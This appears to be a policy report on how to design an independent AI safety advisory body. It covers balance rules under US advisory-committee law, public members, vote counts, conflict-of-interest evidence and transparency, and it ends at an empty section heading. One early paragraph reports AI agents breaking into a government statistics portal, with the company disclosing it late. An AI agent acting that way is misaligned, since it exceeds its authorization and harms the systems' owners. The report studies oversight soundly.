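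A disaster at one AI company could lead governments to restrict them all, as nuclear plant owners feared after Three Mile Island. But this shared risk gives each company too little reason to be careful. Suppose five developers would each lose $200 billion after a disaster, whichever of them caused it. If one spent $5 billion on a safety measure that lowered the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, it would save the five companies an expected $10 billion, but only $2 billion of that would go to the company that paid. If all five had to take the measure, with the same effect each time, each would spend $5 billion and save an expected $10 billion. Companies in this position should want a body that can force them all to act.

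Competition makes the problem worse. Most nuclear plants in 1979 belonged to local monopolies, so a careful owner did not lose customers to a careless one. An AI developer that delays a release may lose customers within weeks. A company may also hope that the government will punish only the company at fault. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, Anthropic's customers could turn to its rivals. Chinese developers could also cause an accident that damages the whole industry, even if they never join a US body.

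AI companies are also harder to inspect than nuclear operators. A visiting engineer can learn how a rival runs its reactor without taking away its business, but an engineer who sees a rival AI company's training methods may learn its most valuable secrets. Outside groups such as METR and Redwood Research examine frontier models, but the developers decide how much they see, on what terms and for how long, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). Johnson also reported that OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government statistics portal in June 2026 and that the company did not learn of it until August. Australia's prime minister said that OpenAI told the government only on September 10, in a message to a general email inbox.

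Secrecy need not rule out inspection, however. Several cloud companies gave the Cyber Safety Review Board private details of their security, and its members could not share those details with their employers. OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's public models in 2025, although that revealed much less than an inspection of unreleased models would. An AI body could employ its own inspectors instead of borrowing staff from rivals, if it could pay enough to attract people who understand the models.

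Congress is considering another way to get information. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member board that would investigate attacks by AI agents, including near misses, and could subpoena witnesses. The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them. The board would not assign legal fault, so any penalty would have to come from somewhere else. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published in November, describes a separate bipartisan proposal.

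Penalties are the easiest of the four conditions to create. AI developers don't share accident costs as the nuclear industry does, but a law could require them to insure one another. Each would then have a financial reason to object to another's carelessness. Insurers might struggle to set a price, though, because they have little experience of AI disasters and the losses could exceed what any pool could pay. Unless Congress allowed it, an agreement among developers to punish one of their own could also break antitrust law, as King and Lenox note of trade associations.

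The US has no AI regulator comparable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and its voluntary testing framework sets no clear threshold for stopping a release over poor test results. An industry inspector who found a dangerous model could warn the government but wouldn't know whether anyone would act. In the EU, an inspector could warn the European Commission, which has the power under the AI Act to fine developers and require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

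## Who should sit on an AI safety advisory body?

An AI safety body needs people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for the companies that build them. It also needs members willing to vote against those companies. The safest way to get both is to have company experts attend and answer questions, but give votes only to people without ties to the companies. Adding a few public members to a board that the companies control would achieve much less.

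### The balance requirement

FACA requires an advisory committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and for the committee's functions. It also forbids inappropriate influence by special interests or by whoever appoints the members. But the act does not specify which points of view matter or how many seats each should get.

This vagueness long made judges reluctant to enforce the requirement. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court will not review a decision that the law leaves entirely to an agency, and some judges treated committee balance as such a decision because they saw no meaningful standard to apply. Others reviewed it but deferred heavily to the agency, according to Walters, in *The Justiciability of Fair Balance Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act*.

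Critics of industry-heavy committees usually lost in court. The Agriculture Department's committee on microbes in food had 18 members, six of them food company employees and none from a consumer or public health group, according to Quimbee's *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee*. The advocacy group Public Citizen sued and lost on appeal in 1989, but the three judges could not agree on the law. One thought the committee was balanced enough for technical work, another thought courts should not decide the question, and the third dissented. A federal trial court complained of a "legal quagmire" in *Public Citizen v. DHHS* (1992). In a case about trade advisory committees, the Ninth Circuit (2008), the federal appeals court for the western states, held that it could not review whether a committee was balanced.

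The First Circuit, which covers most of New England, took the opposite view in 2020, when it let a lawsuit over the EPA's advisory committees proceed. The EPA had barred scientists who held its research grants from serving on the committees. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that this disproportionately excluded university scientists and so tilted the committees toward regulated industries, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler* (2020). Judge William Kayatta wrote that fairness and balance are "not foreign to courts", Courthouse News reported.

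The dispute also shows how a rule that seems to protect independence can favor industry. An AI advisory body would have the same problem if it barred researchers with government or foundation grants but reserved seats for company staff.

### The vaccine committee case

A major recent test of the balance requirement concerns the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends vaccines to the US government and whose recommendations affect which ones insurers must cover. In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members, saying the committee had persistent conflicts of interest. He announced the first replacements two days later. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued.

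On March 16, 2026, Judge Brian Murphy ruled that the new membership probably violated FACA. The committee's charter called for experts in vaccines or immunization, but he found that only six of the 15 current members had meaningful experience with vaccines, even on a generous reading. Choosing members normally took about two years and included a broad call for candidates, but this time it took a few months at most. Murphy blocked 13 of the appointees and suspended the votes the committee had taken under Kennedy.

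The charter gave Murphy the kind of standard that earlier judges said they lacked. The founders of an AI body could set a similar standard for independence, for example by requiring in its charter that most members have no income from AI developers. They should not count on the agency to do this later, because in December 2025 the government stopped requiring agencies to write a plan for each committee's balance.

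Murphy's ruling is preliminary and concerned expertise, so it does not establish that a committee full of well-qualified company scientists would be unlawful. The government appealed only the block on the 13 appointees, and at a hearing on October 6 the appeals judges questioned whether Murphy had justified that block (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*).

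The lawsuit stopped an unbalanced vaccine committee, but a balanced one has not yet replaced it. The committee has not met since the March ruling, and decisions on measles and seasonal vaccines have stalled, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). The health department is taking nominations for new members until December 31.

A court may also rule too late. In *NACA et al v. CFPB* (2021), a challenge to a taskforce on consumer finance law, part of the case became moot because the taskforce released its report before the court ruled. The ruling on the vaccine committee came nine months after Kennedy replaced its members. An AI committee with a few months to report would probably finish before a court could rule on its membership.

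### What happens to public members

Many boards reserve seats for members of the public. The most detailed evidence on how these seats work comes from the state boards that license occupations such as medicine and hairdressing. In *Foxes at the Henhouse*, Allensworth (2017) identified 1,790 of these boards and found that the law requires 1,515 of them (85%) to have a majority of members who work in an occupation the board regulates.

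She then read minutes from more than 80 boards and found that practitioners had even more control than it appeared from the statutes. Public seats were often empty, sometimes for years. Physician assistants held only four of the nine seats on their Massachusetts board, but they were a majority at 84% of its meetings from 2014 on. New Jersey's court reporting board was supposed to have six members, but at some meetings only two attended, both court reporters. Other boards did not let public members vote on licensing exams, or left decisions to committees that practitioners controlled.

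The public members who did attend often had little relevant background. The three on the Texas acupuncture board were an interior designer, a retired schoolteacher and the president of a construction company, and none claimed experience as a consumer advocate. Vermont paid members of its licensing boards only $50 a day. Allensworth recommends recruiting economists and experienced consumer advocates, and either paying them more or assigning state employees to the job.

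The minutes cover only about 5% of the boards, and Allensworth did not test whether boards with more active public members made better decisions. But the public has no influence through a vacant seat, so a new body should at least make sure that its public members are present and can vote.

### The dental board decision

A board that practitioners control may also break antitrust law. Dentists held six of the eight seats on North Carolina's dental board, which ordered non-dentists, who charged less than dentists, to stop offering teeth whitening. The Federal Trade Commission brought a case against the board and won in the Supreme Court in 2015.

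States are generally immune from federal antitrust law when they choose to restrict competition. The Court held that when "active market participants" make up a controlling number of a board's decision-makers, the board shares this immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of the board's decisions and be able to veto or change them. Allensworth counted more than a dozen lawsuits against licensing boards in the two years after the ruling.

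The Court did not define a "controlling number". Allensworth argues that practitioners control a decision whenever they could carry it by voting together, even with a minority of the board's seats. A minority could do this if enough other members were absent or had no vote.

The ruling matters most for an AI body that a state creates and allows to restrict competition, for example by licensing developers. A federal committee that only gives advice is less exposed because the agency it advises makes the decision. But companies could still face an antitrust suit if they used the committee's meetings to agree to keep a rival out of the market.

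### Giving outsiders real power

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a much stronger role for outsiders. Under their version of tripartism, a public interest group would have:

- access to all the information the regulator has;
- a seat at the table when the regulator negotiates with a company;
- the same right as the regulator to take violations to court.

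Together, these powers would discourage a regulator from overlooking a failed safety test, because it would know that the group had seen the result and could sue.

A company can try to capture the group as well, with donations, job offers or friendly treatment. Ayres and Braithwaite propose letting other groups compete for the role, so that a group that becomes too close to the industry can be replaced. They also recognize that a group could be hostile enough to ruin useful cooperation between the regulator and the company.

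Full access would be harder to arrange in AI than in most industries, since test results may reveal how to make a weapon or break into a computer system. A group could have a few staff with security clearances read the sensitive material. This would slow competition for the role, because any new group would also need cleared staff.

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, proposed a weaker arrangement in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026). The six companies that signed the September accord with the White House (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) could start a self-regulatory organization. Public interest groups, government AI laboratories, and banks and health care companies that use frontier AI would then join. These added members would advise on safety standards, and could object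 publicly or appeal to a government overseer if the organization rejected their advice.

The right to appeal is valuable, but the proposal does not give these groups a right to sue or access to the companies' test results. Without those results, they might not know when to object. Nguyen would also have civil society groups nominate a single organization to explain which harms worry them most. That would leave little room for the competition Ayres and Braithwaite wanted.

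### Money, staff and separate advice

Equal numbers of seats do not give each side equal influence. Environmental groups had seats in EPA's negotiated rulemakings but still lacked some of the information they needed. A company's representative on an AI board could ask dozens of colleagues to analyze a proposal overnight, while a public member might read it alone shortly before the meeting.

Governments can pay for some of this work. California's utility regulator, for example, can order utilities to pay the costs of consumer groups that contribute substantially to its decisions. However, the groups get the money only afterward, so they must first fund the work themselves. An AI advisory body could pay groups in advance from a fee on all large developers. The government would choose the recipients, so no company could threaten to withdraw a grant.

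The body also needs its own staff. If company employees write the background papers and minutes, they will influence which options members consider. Staff who work for the whole body could give every member the same briefing and make sure the companies answer questions before members vote.

Separate technical advice is the most important of these fixes because it lets members check what the companies tell them. Nguyen suggests having a national laboratory such as Sandia, or Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, help decide what to measure. The government's testing center could also help if it had more staff and could share its results with the body without White House approval.

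### Finding independent AI experts

Independent members, who have no job, shares, funding or other income from the regulated companies, are unusually hard to find in AI. Many leading researchers work for developers, or have left but still own shares. University scientists may depend on companies for grants or computing power. Some also hope for a company job that would pay several times their salary, and disclosure forms will not show this.

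Safety groups have funders too. One of the largest funders is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic. Even if a group it funds has no wish to favor Anthropic, other developers could reasonably object if that group held the only public seat.

These groups also have different concerns. Some want to stop the development of more powerful models, while others care more about discrimination or jobs, so one group cannot speak for all of them. It is better to treat them openly as advocates and give seats to several, because opposed advisers can expose each other's exaggerations. An advocate should still count toward an independent majority only if he or she meets the same financial test as everyone else.

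The shortage is less severe if the body does not require every member to have trained a frontier model. It also needs security engineers, infectious disease specialists, statisticians and plane crash investigators, many of whom have no ties to AI companies. The EU allowed for up to 60 independent experts on its scientific panel, so it presumably expected to find a fair number.

The vaccine case is a good reason to name these fields in the charter. The members who Murphy thought lacked the required expertise included an epidemiologist with more than 20 years of research on tuberculosis and other infectious diseases. If an AI body's charter asked only for "AI experts", opponents could make the same objection to a specialist in biological weapons.

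### A vote count

Suppose the six companies that signed the accord each get a vote on an advisory board and always vote together. In practice they would often disagree, but the board should be able to withstand them when they agree. The table shows how many other members it would need to do so. The last column assumes that the company members attend every meeting and that each other member has an 80% chance of attending, independently of the rest.

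| Other members | Votes needed if all attend | Extra votes the companies need | Absences that give the companies a majority | Chance of a company majority at a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 of 12 | 1 | 1 | 74% |
| 7 | 7 of 13 | 1 | 2 | 42% |
| 9 | 8 of 15 | 2 | 4 | 9% |
| 12 | 10 of 18 | 4 | 7 | Less than 1% |

If companies held six seats, seven outsiders could outvote them only if all seven attended and agreed. Nine would be much safer, as long as they were all independent of the companies. If one came from a cloud company and another from an investment firm, and both firms depended on the same developers, the industry could have eight of the 15 votes. Twelve outsiders would provide a large margin, but a board of 18 might be too big to discuss anything in detail.

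Requiring a two-thirds majority would make it easier for companies to block advice. A board of nine outsiders and six company representatives would then need ten votes to act, so the outsiders could not pass anything without a company's support. An advisory body rarely needs such a rule, since the agency can read a dissent alongside the majority's advice.

Allensworth proposes that a licensing board should not have a quorum when most of those present are practitioners. The same rule would stop the six companies from controlling an AI board's meetings, but absences among outside members could then prevent the board from acting. Each outside member should therefore have an alternate who meets the same standard of independence.

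### Companies without votes

Giving the companies no votes would be simpler. Nine independent members could make the decisions after questioning experts from all six companies. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration's drug advisory committees usually include an industry representative who cannot vote. FINRA's board, by contrast, has voting members from the industry but an independent majority.

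Witnesses can still have a lot of influence. Allensworth warns that people in a group tend to defer to whoever seems to know most, and on an AI board that would often be the companies' experts. The voting members should therefore hold their final discussion with their own technical advisers and without the companies.

Companies might share less information with an advisory body if they had no vote on it, though cloud companies cooperated with the Cyber Safety Review Board's review of Microsoft without one. An AI body could ask Congress for the power to demand documents, which would be more reliable than offering votes in exchange for information.

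If companies had no vote on an AI advisory body and all the voting members were federal officials, FACA's requirements on balance and openness might not apply, because the law exempts committees of federal employees. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that Vice President Cheney's energy task force fell under this exemption even if industry executives had joined its discussions, because only officials had a vote or a veto. An AI advisory body should therefore have independent voting members from outside the government.

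### Who appoints the members, and for how long?

Even a well-balanced body can change quickly if one person appoints all its members. By default, members of a federal advisory committee serve as long as the appointing official wishes. This is why Kennedy could replace an entire committee in days and Homeland Security could dismiss its AI board with a memo.

Splitting the appointments would make this harder. On a board with nine voting members, the president could name three and the congressional leaders of each party could name three. No one would choose a majority alone, although a president and congressional leaders from the same party would together choose six. This split would work only for an advisory body, because the Constitution does not let members of Congress appoint officials who enforce federal law.

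Splitting appointments among several officials does not by itself keep industry out. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 and had two cabinet secretaries and the leaders of six congressional committees choose its 15 members. They chose people from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, and the chairman was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Everyone who appoints members should have to follow the same independence rule.

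Trade associations should not control the nominations either. In a later book, Allensworth describes how most members of licensing boards come from their occupation's professional associations, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Why professional licensing doesn't work*. An open call for candidates would reach people the AI companies don't already know.

Staggered terms would slow a takeover further. If the nine members served six-year terms and three terms ended every two years, a new president who made all the appointments would normally need two rounds to appoint a majority. The terms should be long enough for members to learn the subject but not renewable, so that nobody has to please the president to keep a seat.

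None of this would help if the president could dismiss members before their terms ended. Congress would have to write the terms into law and allow dismissal only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court has limited Congress's power to give this protection to officials who enforce the law, so the protection would probably be more secure for a body that only gives advice.

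## Which conflict-of-interest rules work?

The rule with the strongest evidence bars companies from choosing and paying their own inspectors. In a field experiment in India, inspectors reported pollution far more honestly under this rule. The evidence on rules for individual committee members is weaker. Disclosure alone can leave advice as biased as before or make it more biased, and excluding everyone with a conflict can remove much of a committee's expertise.

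### From disclosure to exclusion

The table lists the main rules, roughly from weakest to strongest. A waiver is an exception to recusal.

| Rule | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Members report their financial ties | The ties remain, and listeners must guess how far to discount the advice |
| Recusal | A member stays out of matters that affect his or her interests | Hard to use when most matters affect the same few companies |
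| Waiver | The agency lets a member with a conflict take part anyway | Easy to overuse if nobody sees the reasons |
| Divestment | Members sell their shares | Grants, friendships and hopes of a future job remain |
| Waiting period | People wait before moving between a company and the body, or before handling a former employer's business | Discourages good candidates |
| Exclusion | People with certain ties cannot serve | Shrinks the pool of experts |

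The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) combines the first three on the committees that advise it about new drugs. According to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), members fill in a confidential form before each meeting, listing investments, grants and other interests related to the topic, including those of their spouses and dependent children. If the staff find a conflict, they keep the member out of the meeting or seek a waiver. The agency may grant a waiver if the interest is too small to affect the member's work, or if the need for the member's expertise outweighs the risk. It must publish the size of the interest and its reasons for the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting.

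GAO checked 17 meetings, held between June 2018 and May 2025, of the two FDA advisory committees that review opioids. The FDA sent 496 invitations, and members were recused 15 times. The FDA granted one waiver, to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. It also let members take part seven times despite what it calls an "appearance issue", such as a close relationship with someone who has money at stake, and it does not publish those decisions. Since withdrawing its guidance in 2019, the agency has not published how it identifies a financial conflict, so outsiders cannot tell whether it kept out the right people.

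Recusal suits drug committees because most drugs affect only a few of the companies a member might have ties to. In frontier AI, a decision about one developer's model usually affects all its rivals. A member with shares in one developer might therefore have to sit out nearly every discussion, in which case it would be simpler to appoint someone else.

Waiting periods apply to officials both entering and leaving government. US officials generally stay out of specific cases involving an employer they left within the past year, unless an ethics official authorizes them to take part. Senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving government.

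### Employees and representatives

US law applies stricter conflict-of-interest rules to committee members whom an agency classifies as special government employees than to those it classifies as representatives. Special government employees are outside experts whom the agency expects to work no more than 130 days a year and who owe the government their own best judgment. They commit a crime if they take part in a matter that would affect their own finances or those of a spouse, an employer or a company with which they are negotiating a job. Representatives speak for a company or another group and are not expected to be impartial, so this criminal prohibition does not apply to them.

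The distinction makes sense if agencies use the labels honestly, but some have not. GAO found in 2004 that at least three agencies had long appointed most or all of their advisory committee members as representatives, who face no conflict review, even when the agencies wanted advice on the government's behalf. According to a later GAO account, the Office of Government Ethics responded that July with guidance that expertise does not make someone a representative. A toxicologist, for example, does not represent toxicologists. The Office of Government Ethics (2005) reported that some agencies had then relabeled members as special government employees. But in 2008 GAO said that appointment data suggested some agencies were still misusing the representative label.

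Even advisory committee members who are correctly classified as special government employees can work on general policies that affect their outside employer. A federal ethics regulation allows this as long as the policy affects the employer only as one of a class of companies. An AI company's scientist could therefore advise on a testing rule for all developers. The exemption does not cover the scientist's shares, and if a rule applied to only five companies, it would be hard to call them a class. A new AI body should not leave the scope of the exemption to an ethics lawyer's interpretation.

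Some reformers want to tighten the rules for industry representatives too. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, wrote to the ethics office asking it to make them report their financial ties. In April 2025 the FDA's commissioner went further, announcing that the agency would remove industry representatives from its committees wherever the law allowed.

### Votes on drug committees

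The best data on whether financial ties correlate with favorable votes come from the FDA's advisory committees. In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared members who had ties to the drug's sponsor, the company seeking approval, with those who had no ties to any affected company.

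On FDA advisory committees, members with financial ties only to a drug's sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor compared with members without ties. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting for a drug, a member with ties only to the sponsor would have about a 60% chance. For members who sat on an advisory board only for the sponsor, the odds were 4.97 times as high, which would raise the chance to about 83%. Owning shares in the sponsor or giving paid talks for it was also associated with favorable votes, according to the journal's press release, *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* But members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like those with none.

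These figures do not prove that money changed anyone's vote, since a company may invite scientists onto its advisory board because they already think well of its drug. The result for mixed ties is also less reassuring for AI. Approving one company's drug often hurts its competitors, so a member paid by the company and its competitors has reasons to vote either way. But a safety rule may burden every AI developer, and each developer that pays a scientist would then give them another reason to oppose it.

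In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006), Peter Lurie and colleagues at the advocacy group Public Citizen examined whether excluding members with conflicts would have changed any decisions. They read the records of 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings, but only 1% of committee members' appearances ended in recusal.

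The researchers then took one yes-or-no vote on a drug from each of 76 meetings and recounted it without the people who had conflicts. This made the vote less favorable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favorable at eight, but it never changed which side won. Many of the votes had been unanimous or nearly unanimous, so removing a few people could not change the outcome.

Excluding members with conflicts of interest can change the result of a close vote. In 2005 a committee considered whether three COX-2 painkillers were too dangerous to stay on the market. Members who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes for keeping the drugs on the market, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. If the members who had taken fees had been excluded, the committee would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs. This was one notorious meeting, outside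 the period that Lurie and colleagues studied, so it doesn't show how often exclusion would change a result.

The two studies differ on which ties matter. Lurie and colleagues found a small bias among people with ties to competitors, and none among those with ties to the sponsor. But they had only 11 meetings they could use to test sponsor ties, too few to detect a moderate effect. Pham-Kanter's much larger sample therefore deserves more weight on that point.

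Excluding people with conflicts of interest can also make a committee less expert. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found only a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader definition, members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. After an act of Congress effectively kept members with conflicts off FDA advisory committees, the average member's expertise fell sharply and votes for approval rose, presumably the opposite of what Congress wanted. The act may not have caused the rise, because the drugs under review may also have changed over those years. The fall in expertise is easier to explain, because companies hire the experts who know most.

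Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and found mixed evidence on whether financial ties are linked to members' votes. The link was much clearer for members of the public who testified at the meetings, where speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favorable testimony. The FDA encourages these speakers to disclose their ties but does not require it. Some companies pay for patients to travel to the meetings, so part of the link may come from which patients they choose to bring.

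### Why disclosure can make advice worse

Disclosure is the least burdensome rule and the most common, but it depends on listeners being able to correct for a bias once they know about it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in a 2005 experiment. Students guessed the value of coins in jars that they saw briefly and from a distance. Other students, who got a better look, advised them. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was too high.

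Advisers who profited from high guesses suggested about $20 on average when the guessers did not know about the conflict, and about $24 when they did. Guessers who knew about it discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, and they earned less than guessers who did not know. Cain and his colleagues suggested that the advisers exaggerated more to offset the discount they expected, as the company does in the cheap-talk model, and that they may also have felt free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning.

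The same three researchers reported similar effects in 2011 with estimates of house prices. Sunita Sah, Cain and Loewenstein found in a 2013 paper that people trusted an adviser less after hearing of a conflict but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser revealed the conflict, or when people could decide in private.

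Other experiments limit these findings. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters reported in 2013 that disclosure neither hurt nor helped in their version. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found in 2009 that disclosure reduced bias when investors could punish a dishonest adviser. In a 2014 study by Sah and Loewenstein, advisers who could turn down a conflict were more likely to do so if they would have to disclose it. Unlike a student guessing at coins, a regulator also has staff and deals with the same advisers for years.

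An AI advisory body should ask for disclosures before it appoints anyone, while a candidate can still give up a consulting job or the body can choose someone else. Its staff should present any remaining conflicts, and the members should vote after the conflicted adviser has left the room.

### When a company pays its own examiner

A body can have a conflict even if none of its members does. Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Until about 1970 they sold their ratings to investors, but then the largest agencies began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. An agency that gave low ratings could now lose business to a more generous rival.

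The government's inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. But the rating agencies had also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide, and an honest agency could have made the same mistake.

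The rating agencies' switch to charging bond issuers gives a better test of whether payment affected ratings. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. After Standard & Poor's began charging, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The increase came among bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit, where an agency had the most to gain from generous ratings.

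In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign a rating agency to certain new securities, so that issuers could no longer choose the agency. The final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted such a system. Investors who pay for ratings can also be biased, because those who already own a bond do not want it downgraded.

A similar reform did go ahead in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants had to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to run a two-year experiment at 473 plants, and published the results in 2013. A randomly chosen group, about half the plants, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

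- the auditor was assigned at random instead of chosen by the plant;
- a central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee;
- independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles such as soot and dust, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditing firms worked under both systems, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it the most.

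This is stronger evidence than the drug studies because chance decided which plants got the new rules. But the researchers tested the changes as a package, so it is unclear how much the random assignment, the payments and the repeat measurements each contributed. The regulator could also punish plants that broke the limit. And a second engineer could check a reading by measuring the same chimney, whereas two AI evaluators may not agree on how to test whether a model would deceive its users.

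### Shares, grants and access in AI

AI researchers' shares can be worth millions of dollars. If a committee member owns $5 million of shares in a developer, and a strict testing rule would lower the company's value by 2%, the rule would cost the member $100,000. Some limits on shareholdings are too high to catch this conflict. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, a review of conflict rules for medical panels, lists 5% ownership of a company as one threshold that US research agencies had used for disclosure. In a developer worth $500 billion, a 5% stake would be worth $25 billion. The FDA once had a better rule, which automatically excluded anyone with more than $100,000, or more than 15% of their wealth, in an affected company.

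Selling the shares solves this problem but may be expensive. Federal officials who must sell shares to take a job can often postpone the tax on their gains, but special government employees do not qualify. Congress could extend this relief to members of an AI body. Staff who leave a developer early may also lose shares they have not fully earned. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon gave up his equity when he left Anthropic, but a body can't rely on many people doing the same.

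Grants and free computing time are harder to trace because they often go to a member's employer. A company's link to an adviser can also run through several other parties. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that a White House adviser and staff he brought in had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. The staff later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported, but they could have held those views anyway.

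Disclosure forms can easily miss committee members' indirect ties to industry. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 FDA drug committee meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At 11%, the group had money from the sponsor of the drug under review. The FDA's form covers such ties in a section called "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2% of the form. An AI advisory body should therefore ask whether developers provide income or computing credits to each member, the member's employer, or any group the member helps to run.

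Evaluators also depend on developers for access, a conflict that no change in payment would remove. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers grant access one release at a time, so an evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not get the next model, even if a foundation pays all its bills. In Gujarat, the plants had to be audited whether they liked the auditor or not. AI evaluators need similar protection, such as several years of access that a developer cannot withdraw after bad results. Nguyen and colleagues propose putting funding and access in the same multiyear agreement for this reason.

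The body could ban evaluators from joining a developer for a year after testing its models, so that the prospect of a better-paid job there influences them less. It would probably need to pay them during that year, or many of the best would not apply.

### How strict is too strict?

Members of the EU's scientific panel must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, not just the company whose model they are discussing. They must also declare their interests publicly and may not take instructions from anyone. The AI Office has to manage any conflicts that arise.

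A "provider" under the Act can be a small firm that sells medical software, so the standard could exclude a scientist who has never worked on a frontier model. The Act is less exact about other ties, setting no limit in euros for shares or grants and no number of years after which an old job stops mattering. The AI Office must therefore use its judgment, and it would be easier to trust if it published the limits it applies.

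The US testing center had a much less orderly dispute over independence in April 2026. The Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it. He was out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*. The department did not give that reason. In Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), an official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. At the time, the administration was in a public fight with Anthropic over military use of the company's models.

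Burns's background raised a fair question, since the center's director oversees tests of models made by Anthropic, his former employer. The usual remedy would have been for him to sell any shares he still held and leave decisions about Anthropic to a deputy for a year or two. Nobody has published a finding that this would have been inadequate. A rule excluding anyone who had worked at a developer would have prevented the UK's institute from hiring its senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Excluding only former Anthropic employees would punish a company the administration disliked and do little for the center's independence.

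An AI body could avoid both problems by treating current and past ties differently. People with current ties to a developer should not run tests or vote. People who have left a developer and sold their shares should be able to serve, but should stay out of matters involving their former employer for two years. The body could grant waivers to members with rare skills if it publishes the reasons and the amount of money involved before they take part. Congress capped the number of FDA waivers in 2007 and removed the cap in 2012. A low cap would make an AI body save its waivers for the few experts it could not replace.

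## How much of the body's work should be public?

An AI advisory body should publish its members' names, the companies they meet, the evidence they receive and the reasons for their advice. It has better reasons to keep its discussions private, at least for a few years. Studies of the Federal Reserve suggest that people who expect the public to read their words prepare more but disagree less. Some test results also need protection because they could help attackers or reveal trade secrets, but that seldom justifies withholding everything.

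### What FACA opens, and what it leaves closed

Besides requiring a public charter, FACA requires an agency to announce each committee meeting in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, normally at least 15 days ahead. Anyone may attend or send in a written statement. The committee must keep detailed minutes of who came, what they discussed and what they concluded, and the chair must certify that the minutes are accurate. The public can also read the drafts, studies and working papers the committee used.

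An agency can close a meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets, among other reasons, if it explains the decision in writing. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records, has similar exceptions. FOIA's exception for business information used to require proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm. In 2019 the Supreme Court dropped that requirement for information that a company normally keeps private and gives to the government under a promise of privacy. Many AI test results would probably qualify.

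FACA's rules generally do not cover subcommittees that report to a parent committee, so an agency can have a subcommittee do most of the work in private before the parent discusses the result in public. A federal rule requires the subcommittee to meet openly if its parent will adopt the advice without further discussion, but a brief discussion may be enough to avoid this requirement. Officials can also call a group informal and say it meets only to exchange information.

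### Two lawsuits over secret committees

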